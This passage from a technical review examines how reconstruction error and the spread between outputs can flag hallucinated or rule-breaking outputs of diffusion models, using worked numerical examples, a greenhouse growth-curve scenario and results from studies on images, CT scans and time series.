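Real networks may not behave like the ideal denoiser. For example, a network that has learned nothing and always estimates the noise as zero would return its input with the added noise still in it. Every output would then have a combined error of about 0.01, however badly it broke the rule. Low errors are therefore informative only if the same denoiser gives high errors to outputs that break the rule.

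Rules may be hard to learn. Wang and Pehlevan analysed the training of a simplified linear denoiser and found that a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. A direction that breaks a rule has hardly any variance in the data, so the model learns it last. They saw the same pattern in experiments with deep fully connected networks, the type that Wichitwechkarn and colleagues use. But convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, learned many directions at almost the same time.

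Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, tested rule learning directly. In one of their four tasks, they trained a diffusion model on simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The coarse rule was that the sun and shadow must be on opposite sides of the pole. The precise rule was that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow must lie on a straight line. They generated 2,000 pictures for each task. Between a quarter and two fifths lacked a required element or were otherwise unusable. Of the rest, only one picture across all four tasks broke a coarse rule. The pictures followed the precise rules much less well, and the relations measured in them clearly departed from the true ones. Han and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model with a two-layer network, that standard diffusion training leaves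 a persistent error in the learned rule.

A denoiser like this would probably detect a shadow on the wrong side of the pole but might miss one that was slightly too long. The time-series denoisers are also imperfect, since their own outputs break the rules to some extent.

### Wrong inputs that a network reproduces faithfully

A more general objection comes from anomaly detection, where researchers have long used similar scores. They train a network on normal examples, such as pictures of undamaged products, and flag any new picture that it reproduces badly. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) points out that a network can learn the shape of normal data only where it has training data, so there is no guarantee of how the reconstruction error behaves elsewhere.

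Ordinary reconstruction training penalises a network for changing good inputs but not for leaving bad inputs unchanged. Diffusion training is somewhat better because it also penalises leaving Gaussian noise in place. At the lowest noise level, though, this covers only inputs whose entries are within a few hundredths of good data, which excludes an answer that is wrong by 4.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild points arbitrarily far from its training data. For example, if all the training points lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the line where both coordinates are equal, the network can store each point as a single number, and it will rebuild (1000, 1000) just as well.

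They then trained a nonlinear autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for odd images that it reproduced well. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss for any real training digit was 8.47. They had to search for this image, and the problem appeared only for some choices of digits and random starting weights, so the result shows that such inputs exist but not that a model would often generate one. But a user who generates many answers and keeps the one with the lowest combined error is also searching, and may end up with an answer that the denoiser reproduces well even though it is unlike the training data.

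The error can also miss a bad output when the data follow different rules at different times. If a greenhouse always has either its heater on or its vents open, but never both, then all the data lie on the two axes of a plot of heater power against vent opening. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear network that preserves every point on both lines must preserve the whole plane that contains them. It would return (3, 3), with the heater on and the vents open, unchanged, so the error would be zero. A nonlinear network can avoid this, but training it only to reconstruct good data doesn't guarantee that it will.

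Yamaç and colleagues also trained autoencoders on clean, high-quality photographs and tested whether they could use the reconstruction error to detect damaged ones. The table gives the AUROC for a plain autoencoder and for a variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to the compressed numbers during training.

| Damage | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
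| Blur | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Rain | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Underwater haze and colour | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 16 settings | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both networks detected added noise almost perfectly, but on average they did no better than guessing. The variational autoencoder did much worse than guessing on blur because it reproduced blurred images better than clean ones. Its squared error on the most strongly blurred images was about a ninth of that on clean images. A time-series model that returns an overly smooth curve might score too well for the same reason.

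The average AUROC rose sharply, to 0.93, when Yamaç and colleagues also trained the plain autoencoder on deliberately damaged images and penalised it for reproducing the damage. The training damage included blur but not rain or underwater haze, and the network detected those two as well. This suggests training a denoiser on data that break the rules as well as on data with Gaussian noise. For the operator, that would mean shifting some temperature curves in the old records and training the network to undo the shift.

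### The same problem in diffusion models

Bad training can make a denoiser reproduce foreign inputs better than its own data, but even a perfect denoiser can do this. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that using the wrong denoiser always adds to the error on foreign inputs, but those inputs may be easier to denoise in the first place, so their total error can still be lower.

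Foreign data can have a lower error than real data because their values are closer to the mean. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise also has variance 1. The ideal denoiser then halves its input, and its mean squared error on real data is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5. For foreign data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the error is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.31.

Javid and colleagues found the same effect in denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. Both denoisers reproduced pictures of house numbers more accurately than the kind of photographs they were trained on. House numbers are simpler and so easier to denoise, and the extra error from using a denoiser trained on other images offset only 18–51% of this advantage.

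Reconstruction scores are still often useful. In the same study, Graham's method of combining many noise levels had an average AUROC of 0.82 over 12 pairs of image datasets. But the AUROC ranged from 0.46, for a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on detecting the similar CIFAR-10, to nearly 1.00, for one trained on house numbers and tested on detecting faces.

Combined error uses only the lowest noise level, where a diffusion model may leave errors in its input almost unchanged. In *SurvAD*, Zhang (2026) pasted 395 artificial defects onto pictures of undamaged products and measured how much of each defect a diffusion model kept at each of five steps. At the noisiest step, the model's prediction kept 34% of the defect present in its input. At the last and least noisy step, it kept 95% of the defect and 99% of ordinary fine detail, so the defect shrank only slightly more than its surroundings.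 *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, calls the faithful reproduction of anomalies an "identity shortcut". One remedy it describes is to mask part of the image so that the model has to infer normal content there. A user could do the same in the second pass by hiding some generated entries and checking whether the model can predict them from the rest.

Zhang attributes much of the problem to inputs that differ from those in training. When the last step received inputs like the training ones, the model kept 78% of the defect. Combined error has a similar mismatch between its inputs and the training inputs when an answer is badly wrong. But Zhang's percentages are for product defects rather than broken numerical rules, and they come from a model that works on compressed images, so they may not carry over to time series.

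### Following a rule beyond the data

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues partly answer the objection. They trained a diffusion model on a small two-dimensional dataset with a nonlinear relation between the coordinates, then computed the combined error at every point of the plane. The error was low wherever the relation held, even in regions without training data. The network had extended the relation beyond the data, which is what the operator needs it to do for an unusually good growth curve.

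An ideal denoiser would not do this if the data have a sharp boundary. As the noise approaches zero, the best possible denoiser moves any input to the closest point where real data can occur, according to *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* (2024). In the original addition example, a and b never exceed 10 in the data, so the valid triples stop at (10, 10, 20). The ideal denoiser would move (21, 22, 43) all the way back there and give it a combined error of about 16, although the sum is correct. (The earlier calculations avoid this by assuming that the plane of valid triples has no edge.)

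The low scores far from the data therefore depend on how the network extrapolates. Bouman and Heskes warn about the same behaviour in their linear autoencoder, which reconstructs distant points by extending the line through its training data. Extrapolation helps only when the real rule continues in the same way. For example, plants grow faster in warmer air only up to a point, and a network trained on cool seasons might wrongly extend the trend past it.

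The two-dimensional test is also much easier to check than a real application. On a plane, one can compute the score everywhere and look for bad inputs with low scores. An input with 72 entries, each with only ten possible values, would have 10⁷² combinations. When a full search is impossible, Bouman and Heskes suggest using an optimisation method to look for such inputs.

As a simpler first test, the operator can take old records, raise the temperature curve by five degrees without changing the growth, and see whether the combined error goes up. If it doesn't, the score is useless for checking temperatures. If it does, the denoiser can detect such errors near the old records. But the new growth curve is better than any in those records, and the operator has no correct answers for repeating the test there.

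## Spread between outputs as a sign of hallucination

The operator can measure how much a model's answers vary without knowing the correct answers, so this is as easy for the new growth curve as for an old one. Researchers hope that answers vary most where they are most likely to be wrong. Whether they do depends on the source of the variation, which can be the denoising step, the random seed or the model itself.

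Trajectory spread needs only one generation. It is the variance of the predicted clean values x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ over a chosen window of K steps, where x̄₀ is their mean:

trajectory spread = (1/K) · Σₜ (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − x̄₀)²

If the predictions for one temperature over four steps are 20, 22, 21 and 21 degrees, the trajectory spread is 0.5.

For sample spread, the user runs the same model N times on the same given entries and changes only the seed, which determines the starting noise and all the fresh noise. With outputs x̂ⱼ and their mean x̄,

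sample spread = (1/N) · Σⱼ (x̂ⱼ − x̄)²

Ensemble spread compares M models that were trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Each model generates N outputs with a mean of x̄ᵢ, and the overall mean is m:

ensemble spread = (1/M) · Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − m)²

When the output is a list of numbers, one computes the spread of each entry, then averages the results or draws them as a map. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studies models that predict how a scene will change after an action. It divides the spread between seeds by the typical change from one step to the next, because outputs differ more in a busy scene even when nothing is wrong.

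Training several models takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of one trained network while it generates, so that each pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different model. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, compared training times for computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles. Training ten separate diffusion models took 441 minutes, and training one with dropout took 47. Their own method, HyperDM, took 49. It trains a second network that turns random numbers into weights for the diffusion model, so each new draw gives a new model. Dropout's averaged images had about three times the squared error of the other two methods' images.

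### Ambiguity in the data and ignorance in the model

Outputs can differ because the data leave the answer open, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. They can also differ because the models have learned different things from limited training data, which is epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only the epistemic kind. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' means

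If one model returns 4 and 6 and another returns 7 and 9, the variance within each model is 1, and the variance between their means, 5 and 8, is 2.25. The variance of all four outputs is 3.25, the sum of the two. Sample spread, the variance within a model, therefore estimates the ambiguity in the data as the model has learned it. Ensemble spread, the variance between the means, estimates the uncertainty about which model is right.

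Estimating ignorance from the variance between the models' means takes many outputs per model, because with N outputs each, chance adds about 1/N of the within-model variance to the estimate. If a user takes only one output from each model, the variance between those outputs estimates the total variance and does not separate the within-model part from the between-model part.

Chan and colleagues tested the decomposition on a problem with a known answer. They trained HyperDM on pairs of numbers in which x is the sine of y plus noise, and had it generate x from y. For true noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the average within-model variance was 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64. The estimates are good except for the smallest, which is double the true value. The variance between models fell from 0.00019 to 0.0000018 as the training set grew from 100 examples to 800. The smaller variance may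 not reflect any real disagreement between the models, since chance alone would produce about 0.000002 with 10,000 outputs per model.

Comparing means can also miss a disagreement between models. If one model always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have a mean of 5, so the ensemble spread is zero. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) suggests comparing whole distributions instead, by combining the precision-recall curves of several trained models. These curves describe how realistic each model's outputs are and how much of the variety in the real data they cover. This helps a developer choose between types of model but does not score a single answer.

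### Wide spread without a fault, and a fault without spread

In the earlier example with the rule a + b = c, a model might receive only c = 10. If a and b were independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 10 in the training data, a perfect model returns every a between 0 and 10 with equal probability and sets b to 10 − a. Its first outputs might be (4, 6), (9, 1) and (2, 8). The sample spread of a is 100/12, or about 8.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9.

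No output breaks the rule, and the given 10 never changes. The spread correctly indicates that any one output probably differs from the original triple, which might have been 3, 7 and 10. For someone like the farm operator, who only needs a pair that works, this is a false alarm. The ensemble spread of several perfect models would be zero, because each has a mean of 5. That is also correct, since the uncertainty comes from the data and more training would not remove it.

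Low spread would not rule out hallucination either. A model that always answered 4 and 7 would have no spread but would break the rule every time.

The opposite failure can occur with only two numbers, u and v. They are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, but a model has wrongly learned 0.95. The model is given the exact value of u and has to generate v. Given u, the mean of v is the correlation times u, and its variance is 1 minus the square of the correlation.

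| | Mean of v for a known u | Variance of v for a known u |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5u | 0.75 |
| Model | 0.95u | 0.10 |

The residual is zero because the model returns u unchanged, and the sample spread is only 0.10. But if we use the model's mean as the prediction, the true mean squared error is 0.75 + (0.95 − 0.5)² = 0.95, nearly ten times the reported variance. Even a perfect model would have an error of 0.75.

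As the number of samples grows, their variance converges to the true aleatoric uncertainty only if the model has learned the right distribution. In this example, it converges to 0.10, but the true ambiguity is 0.75. *DIFR3CT* (2024), which reconstructs CT scans from a few X-rays, treats the sample variance as converging to the true uncertainty. A model can also learn variation unrelated to the object. *ARCO* (2026), which presents a method for producing blood-vessel images from eye scans, warns that the spread of repeated samples may reflect noise copied from the scanner.

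An ensemble can reveal the problem if its members make different mistakes. If five models trained on small samples have learned correlations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their ensemble spread for v rises from 0.02 when u = 1 to 0.18 when u = 3, so it is larger for unusual given values, as the operator needs. But if all five learned 0.95 from the same unrepresentative records, the ensemble spread would be zero.

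### Outputs in the gaps between clusters

Aithal and colleagues proposed trajectory spread to detect outputs in the gaps between clusters, such as a 1.5 when the real data lie around 1 and 2. They call the production of such outputs mode interpolation and traced it to the smoothness of the network. When little noise remains, an ideal denoiser returns about 1 for an input just below 1.5 and about 2 for one just above. A network has trouble learning this sharp jump and returns values in between. When they replaced the network's estimates with exact ones, the in-between outputs disappeared. These outputs also became rarer with more training data and when the clusters were further apart.

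Predictions near the jump are unstable. For clusters centred at 1 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a small change in input at the midpoint changes an ideal denoiser's prediction by 5.6 times as much. At the centre of a cluster, the prediction changes by only 0.06 times as much as the input. In the experiments, predictions for valid outputs settled over about the last 20 steps, while those for outputs in the gaps kept changing.

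Aithal and colleagues then removed the outputs with high trajectory spread:

| Data | Window of steps | Hallucinations removed | Sound outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in 3 clusters | Last 15 | 95% | 98% |
| Points in 25 clusters | Last 20 | 96% | 95% |
| Pictures of shapes | 850 to 700 | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | Not stated | 80% | 81% |

The filter is useful even though about half of the pictures it removes are sound. Of the 7,500 shape pictures generated, about 5%, or 375, were hallucinated. The filter removes 95% of the hallucinated pictures and 5% of the sound ones, which is about 356 of each. Only 0.3% of the remaining pictures are hallucinated.

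The result for hands is both weaker and less certain. It comes from about 130 images labelled by eye, of which 40 had missing or extra fingers, so the 80% could easily be off by 12 percentage points. The best window also differs between datasets, so someone without labelled hallucinations would have little to guide them in choosing one.

Later studies support the explanation. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) made networks smoother by penalising large weights or using less training data, and both changes produced more outputs in the gaps. Training the network to be less smooth reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) investigates whether the curvature of the learned density can identify the uncertain regions.

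*RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also looks at the surroundings of a point instead of its path. At each step, the method shifts the current image slightly and checks whether the network's output changes abruptly. On photographs of animals, faces and hands, the method detected over 70% of hallucinated images and corrected more than 25%. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses the original trajectory score for generated video.

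Researchers have also adapted the idea to language models that write by denoising a whole answer over several steps. *DeMTS* (2026) records how uncertain the model is about each word at each step and trains a detector on the resulting curves. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) trains one on when each word becomes fixed and how confident the model was just before. On the group of hallucinations that was hardest to detect, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.79. Both detectors need labelled examples, unlike the original score. (On time series, trajectory spread failed to detect broken rules.)

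Outputs that fall between clusters are also a good test for measures of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on a grid of nine clusters. BayesDiff, the earlier method, combines the sampler's noise with uncertainty about the network's weights, and it gave low uncertainty to outputs in the gaps. The paper's own method, FLARE, holds the noise fixed and estimates how much the output would change if the weights varied within the range that the training data allow, and it gave those outputs high uncertainty. Restricting the calculation to the network's last layer, a common way to reduce computation, removed the high uncertainty in the gaps, so FLARE uses a random selection of weights from all layers.

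Gupta and colleagues also generated sine waves of two kinds, kept the half with the lowest uncertainty, and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. Filtering with FLARE removed 93% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, compared with 13% for BayesDiff. This shows that the waves FLARE kept resembled the training data. The test could not measure how closely each output matched a true wave, because there was no true wave to compare it with.

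For images, whether spread is informative can depend on what is measured. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, generated each image several times from the same noise, using a different version of the model's last layer each time. Pixel variance was a poor indicator of quality, because two images can look the same and still differ in many pixels. They therefore used a pretrained network to convert each image into features that describe its content, and measured the variation in those features. Discarding the 2,000 most uncertain of 12,000 images by this measure improved the quality of the rest more than discarding images by earlier uncertainty measures.

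### Comparing outputs with a reference free of hallucinations

Spread alone does not distinguish harmless noise from false structure. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, try to separate them by comparing the model's outputs with a reference distribution that contains noise but no hallucinations. They make the reference by adding noise to the true image, with no machine learning involved, so that it looks as noisy as the outputs. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, p for the outputs and q for the reference:

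H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx)

The Hellinger distance H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If both are normal with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by d, then H = √(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)).

Tivnan and colleagues tested the index on electron microscope images of brain tissue, with simulated noise like that of a fast scan. For each image they simulated 64 noisy measurements and reconstructed them all with a diffusion model. Less noise in the measurements lowered both the squared error and the index. Running more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index.

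For example, the reconstructions of a single pixel could be wrong by 1 on average, and more denoising could reduce only their random variation.

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Mean squared error | Hallucination index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.93 |

The systematic error is 1 in every row. The index rises because the noise falls, so this error makes up a larger share of the difference between the output and the truth. A high index therefore need not mean a large false structure. As Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge, a model that returns noiseless images always scores 1, however accurate it is.

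The index covers a case that null-space maps miss. If a camera records every pixel with some noise, the null space is empty, but a denoising model can still replace the noise with false detail. However, computing the index requires the true image, so researchers can use it to compare methods on test data but not to check a new scan. It also assumes that the outputs follow a normal distribution with the same noise pattern everywhere.

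### Whether the spread has the right size

A spread is calibrated if it matches the errors that actually occur. One test is coverage, the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the model's stated interval. A 90% interval should contain the truth in about 90% of cases. Another test is the spread-to-error ratio, which divides the typical spread by the typical error of the mean output:

ratio = √(average sample spread) / √(average squared error of the mean output)

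With many samples per case, a calibrated model has a ratio of about 1. A lower ratio means that the model is overconfident. (With few samples, the mean output is itself noisy, and the ratio needs a correction.)

The model that learned a correlation of 0.95 fails both tests. Its ratio is √(0.10/0.95), or 0.32. Its 90% interval extends 0.51 on either side of its prediction and contains the true v only about 40% of the time.

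*DIFR3CT* gives the general reason that spread can miss errors. The mean squared error of the outputs is the sum of their squared bias and their variance, and spread measures only the variance. If the true value is 10 and a model returns 6, 7 and 8, the mean squared error is 9.67, of which 9 is squared bias and 0.67 is variance. A close relation between spread and error therefore suggests that a model has little bias, which is how *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) interprets the high correlation it found.

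With enough past cases, a user can multiply the spread by a constant to make its size right on average. Widening the overconfident model's intervals by a factor of about 3.1 brings their average coverage to 90%. But the corrected intervals contain the truth 94% of the time when u = 0 and only 62% of the time when u = 3. Values near 3 are rare, so they have little effect on the average, but the operator's input is of this unusual kind.

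A spread can rank cases correctly by error even if it is badly calibrated. For example, a spread that is always a tenth of the error is far too small but puts the cases in perfect order. If the spread is the same for every case, it may be calibrated on average but cannot rank them.

Wang and colleagues tested how well spread ranks errors on simulated methane flames. Their model reconstructed the flow, the pressure and the concentrations of two gases from 256 temperature readings. They generated 64 outputs for each of 200 flame states. They call the variation among the 64 outputs "ensemble spread", but it is sample spread, because all the outputs came from one trained model. The rank correlation between this spread and the error of the mean output was 0.654, where 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

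The practical benefit was smaller than that figure suggests. Keeping only the 40 states with the least spread lowered the average error by 12.2%, and keeping 160 lowered it by 4.6%. A rank correlation can be high while these reductions are small if most states are about equally hard, because it ignores the size of the differences. The other generative models did worse, with reductions below 1% when 160 states were kept.

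Wang and colleagues also report the continuous ranked probability score, which for a single quantity is the energy score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Their model scored 0.067 and the next best 0.100. The score improves with accuracy as well as with suitable spread, so it does not show separately whether the spread is the right size. Wang and colleagues leave tests on independent simulations to future work, so we do not know how well the ranking would hold for a different flame.

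### Why lifelike outputs carry more uncertainty

Making a restoration less variable also makes it look less real. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that this trade-off applies to every restoration problem in which the data do not determine the object. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which for a single normally distributed number is its variance, and visual quality by how closely the distribution of a method's outputs matches that of the true objects with the same data. A method with perfect visual quality has at least twice the inherent uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains about the true object once the data are known.

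Their simplest case is a number X with variance 1, measured with noise of variance σ². If σ² is also 1, the variance of X given the measurement is 0.5. The best single estimate is half the measurement, and its error also has variance 0.5. But these estimates vary less than X does. To match the distribution of X, a method has to add random variation with variance 0.5. This variation is unrelated to the true value, so the error variance doubles to 1.

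The result is a lower bound on error, so a method can do much worse. It applies to the difference between output and truth, which the spread of a model's own outputs may understate. Cohen and colleagues tested methods for sharpening photographs and filling in missing regions and found, as expected, that none combined high visual quality with low uncertainty. They could not compute the entropy of whole images, so they used an upper bound based on the variation of the errors. The experiments therefore illustrate the theorem but do not test it exactly.

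When the data fit many possible truths, a good generator's outputs normally vary widely. A small spread is more worrying if the outputs look real, because realistic outputs that fit the data and are close together must be wrong for at least one of those truths.

### Confidence outside the training range

Spread between outputs is least dependable on inputs unlike the training data, where users most need a warning. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's outputs vary more on such inputs, and the network can return the same wrong answer for every seed.

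Chan and colleagues tested the spread between outputs on two altered inputs. They added metal implants along the spine in a CT scan, and a hot spot over northeastern Canada in a weather map used for forecasting. On the scan, the variance between ten separately trained models highlighted the implants, as did the variance between HyperDM's models, but dropout did not. On the weather map, HyperDM isolated the hot spot best, while dropout missed it and marked the central United States instead. Dropout may therefore be a poor substitute for retraining in the cases that matter most, though one altered input of each type is weak evidence.

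Separate models can also agree on a wrong output, because they usually share a design and a training set and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Ten networks trained only on cool seasons, for example, could all extend the same trend too far, and their ensemble spread would be low despite the error.

*Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, a workshop paper on astronomical images, computes how much information about each part of an image comes from the measurement and how much from the prior, and flags the parts where the prior dominates. It does not measure spread. In the example with u and v, it would flag v however confident the model was, because the data contain no direct measurement of v. But it would also flag v if the model had learned the correct correlation. The operator's data measure only growth, so the method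 would flag all 48 generated values, both good and bad.

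## Reconstruction error and spread tested on the same outputs

A useful score has to be higher for bad values than for good ones. The most direct way to compare reconstruction error with spread is to compute both for the same outputs, where the researchers know the truth. Few studies have done this. The study closest to the operator's problem, by Wichitwechkarn and colleagues, compared three kinds of trajectory spread with prompt error and combined error.

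### Time series with a built-in rule

Nobody knows the exact rule behind most real records, so Wichitwechkarn and colleagues made their own. From each of five public datasets they took two real series and calculated a third:

- Electricity: the consumption of two clients, and the difference between them.
- Weather: temperature, humidity, and the vapour pressure deficit that follows from them.
- Traffic: two traffic series, and their sum.
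- Illness: two series of illness statistics, and their difference.
- Transformers: the electrical load on a transformer, the temperature of its oil, and the product of the two.

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues trained on the earliest five sevenths of each dataset and tested on the latest seventh. Three models filled in the gaps. The small diffusion model was trained separately on each dataset, while MOMENT and TIMER had been pretrained on large, general collections of time series and received no further training. The researchers gave MOMENT and TIMER an extra 24 steps of context because neither could otherwise handle a curve with no known values.

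They then measured how badly each output broke the rule, as a percentage of the error of a weak baseline that fills every gap with the training average. The average over all datasets and tasks was 15.3% for the diffusion model, 44.6% for MOMENT and 59.5% for TIMER. The table gives the averages for each task.

| Given entries | Diffusion model | MOMENT | TIMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete curves | 20% | 58% | 78% |
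| One complete curve | 21% | 58% | 73% |
| First half of all three | 5% | 18% | 28% |

MOMENT's errors are unsurprising, because it processes each curve separately. It can fill in the vapour pressure deficit only from other values of the deficit, so it cannot apply the rule to the temperature and humidity it received. TIMER did slightly worse than the baseline on this task, at 103%.

The forecast percentages are harder to interpret. The baseline has the same error in all three tasks, but a forecast made of averages satisfies a sum or difference rule exactly, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The baseline's forecast error should therefore be zero on three of the five datasets. The percentages still show how the three models compare with one another.

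### Which scores followed the broken rules

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues adapted trajectory spread to prompts in three ways. The first measures how much the generated entries vary over the denoising steps. The second measures how far the network's values for the given entries differ from the prompt over those steps. The third runs the whole process again with the finished output as the prompt and measures how far all the entries differ from that output.

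They plotted each score against the true relational error for every dataset and task. Combined error was sensitive to the true error, prompt error was less consistent, and none of the three trajectory spreads was sensitive to it. This is the most direct evidence that a reconstruction score can detect broken rules where a measure of variation fails. However, they reported only scatter plots, without correlation coefficients or AUROC values, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

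They further tested combined error by sorting outputs into three groups: low for scores below the training set's median, high for scores above its upper quartile, and middle for the rest. They compared the true relational errors of the low and high groups using the overlap coefficient, which is 0 if the two distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For example, if 90% of the low group and 5% of the high group have small errors, and all the others have large ones, the overlap is 5% + 10% = 15%.

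| Dataset | Diffusion model | MOMENT | TIMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weather | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Traffic | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Illness | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Transformers | 15.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

The separation is very good except on the transformer data. The diffusion model had also learned the rule for that data worst, with errors of 41% and 51% of the baseline on the two tasks with complete curves. A denoiser that breaks a rule this often is unreliable for detecting violations of it.

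The overlap is always at least as large for the diffusion model's own outputs as for those of MOMENT and TIMER. This may be because the diffusion model was used to check its own outputs. But MOMENT and TIMER also make larger errors, which are easier to detect, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

Two choices probably make the overlap look smaller than it would be in practice. Leaving out the middle group removes the borderline cases. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues also pooled the three tasks, and forecasts break the rules much less than the other outputs. A score could therefore separate the groups partly because it differs between forecasts and other outputs, but a user already knows which task the model performed. The scatter plots, which show the tasks separately, suggest that this difference does not fully explain the separation.

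### Keeping the output with the lowest score

The same score can be used to choose between outputs. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest combined error. MOMENT and TIMER always return the same answer to a given prompt, so the researchers switched on dropout to vary the answers. For the diffusion model, they compared the chosen answer's relational error with the average over all its answers. For MOMENT and TIMER, they compared it with the relational error of the answer produced without dropout.

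The headline results are the largest reductions, 55.0% among 15 combinations of dataset and task for the diffusion model and 47.7% among 30 for the two pretrained models. The average reductions over all combinations were about 31% for the diffusion model, 20% for MOMENT and 30% for TIMER. The smallest reduction was about 4%, for MOMENT's forecasts of illness.

The largest percentage reductions also came where the error was already small. TIMER's 47.7% reduction was for traffic forecasts, where its error was only 4% of the baseline before selection. Selection can't produce a good answer if the model never generates one. When TIMER received only the sum of the two traffic series, its error was 95% of the baseline, and choosing by combined error lowered it by about 20%, to roughly three quarters of the baseline.

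For the diffusion model, the average reduction was 44% when one complete curve was given, 30% when two were given, and 18% for forecasts. The 44% reduction is encouraging for the farm operator, who also supplies one curve and can accept any conditions that fit it.

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues did not test sample spread or ensemble spread as a detector, although they had generated the multiple answers that sample spread requires. They argue that the consistency checks common for language models need clear-cut facts and contradictions, which time series lack. This is a weak reason, because the variance of a temperature is easy to compute and imaging researchers routinely use such variances. Sample spread might have worked well when two complete curves were given, because only one answer is then correct and any variation must be error. It would probably have worked less well with one curve,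 because correct answers then also differ.

### Why trajectory spread worked on clusters but not on rules

Aithal and colleagues used trajectory spread to remove about 95% of hallucinated outputs in their toy problems, but it failed on time series. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues do not test any explanation for this difference, so what follows is interpretation.

One likely reason is that predictions are unstable between two clusters because the ideal answer jumps from one to the other, while a rule such as a + b = c has no such jump. Its valid triples form a continuous plane. Given 1 and 2, a network that had wrongly learned a + b + 1 = c could settle on 4 as smoothly as a correct network settles on 3. A second pass through a correct denoiser would then reveal the error, even though the trajectory showed no sign of it.

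The scores also differ. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the predicted clean value varied over a chosen window, which was only the last 15 or 20 steps in the tests on clusters. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues measured the network's estimate of the list at the next step, which still contains most of the current noise. They averaged over all 1,000 steps in the two versions that measure distance from fixed values.

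Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1. With the noise schedule in the time-series study, a given value of 0 would have a trajectory spread of about 0.78 from noise alone. If a bad output also made the network's values swing by 0.5 during the last 20 steps, the score would rise by less than half a percent. A given value of 2 would have a score of about 1.4, even with a perfect answer, because the noisy list is far from 2 for most of the process. An unusual growth curve would therefore get a high score however good the operator's answer was. Using a shorter window and the predicted clean value might have given a different result, so the experiment does not rule out every form of trajectory spread.

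### Predicted video in simulated worlds

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang found that instability between denoising steps was a good warning sign of hallucination. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million video frames from 200 simulated control tasks, such as playing games and moving robot arms. The model's encoder compresses each frame into a code. A second network predicts the next code from the past codes and the chosen action, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture.

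This chain can fail in three ways. The encoder and decoder may misrepresent the scene from the start, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. The prediction may not reflect the action. Or the scene may change in an impossible way, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang compared three scores that need no labels or extra training:

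- The round-trip residual. They decode the predicted code into a picture, encode the picture again and measure how far the code has moved.
- Instability between denoising steps. This is how much the predicted clean code changes from step to step during the second half of denoising.
- Variance between seeds, for the same past frames and action.

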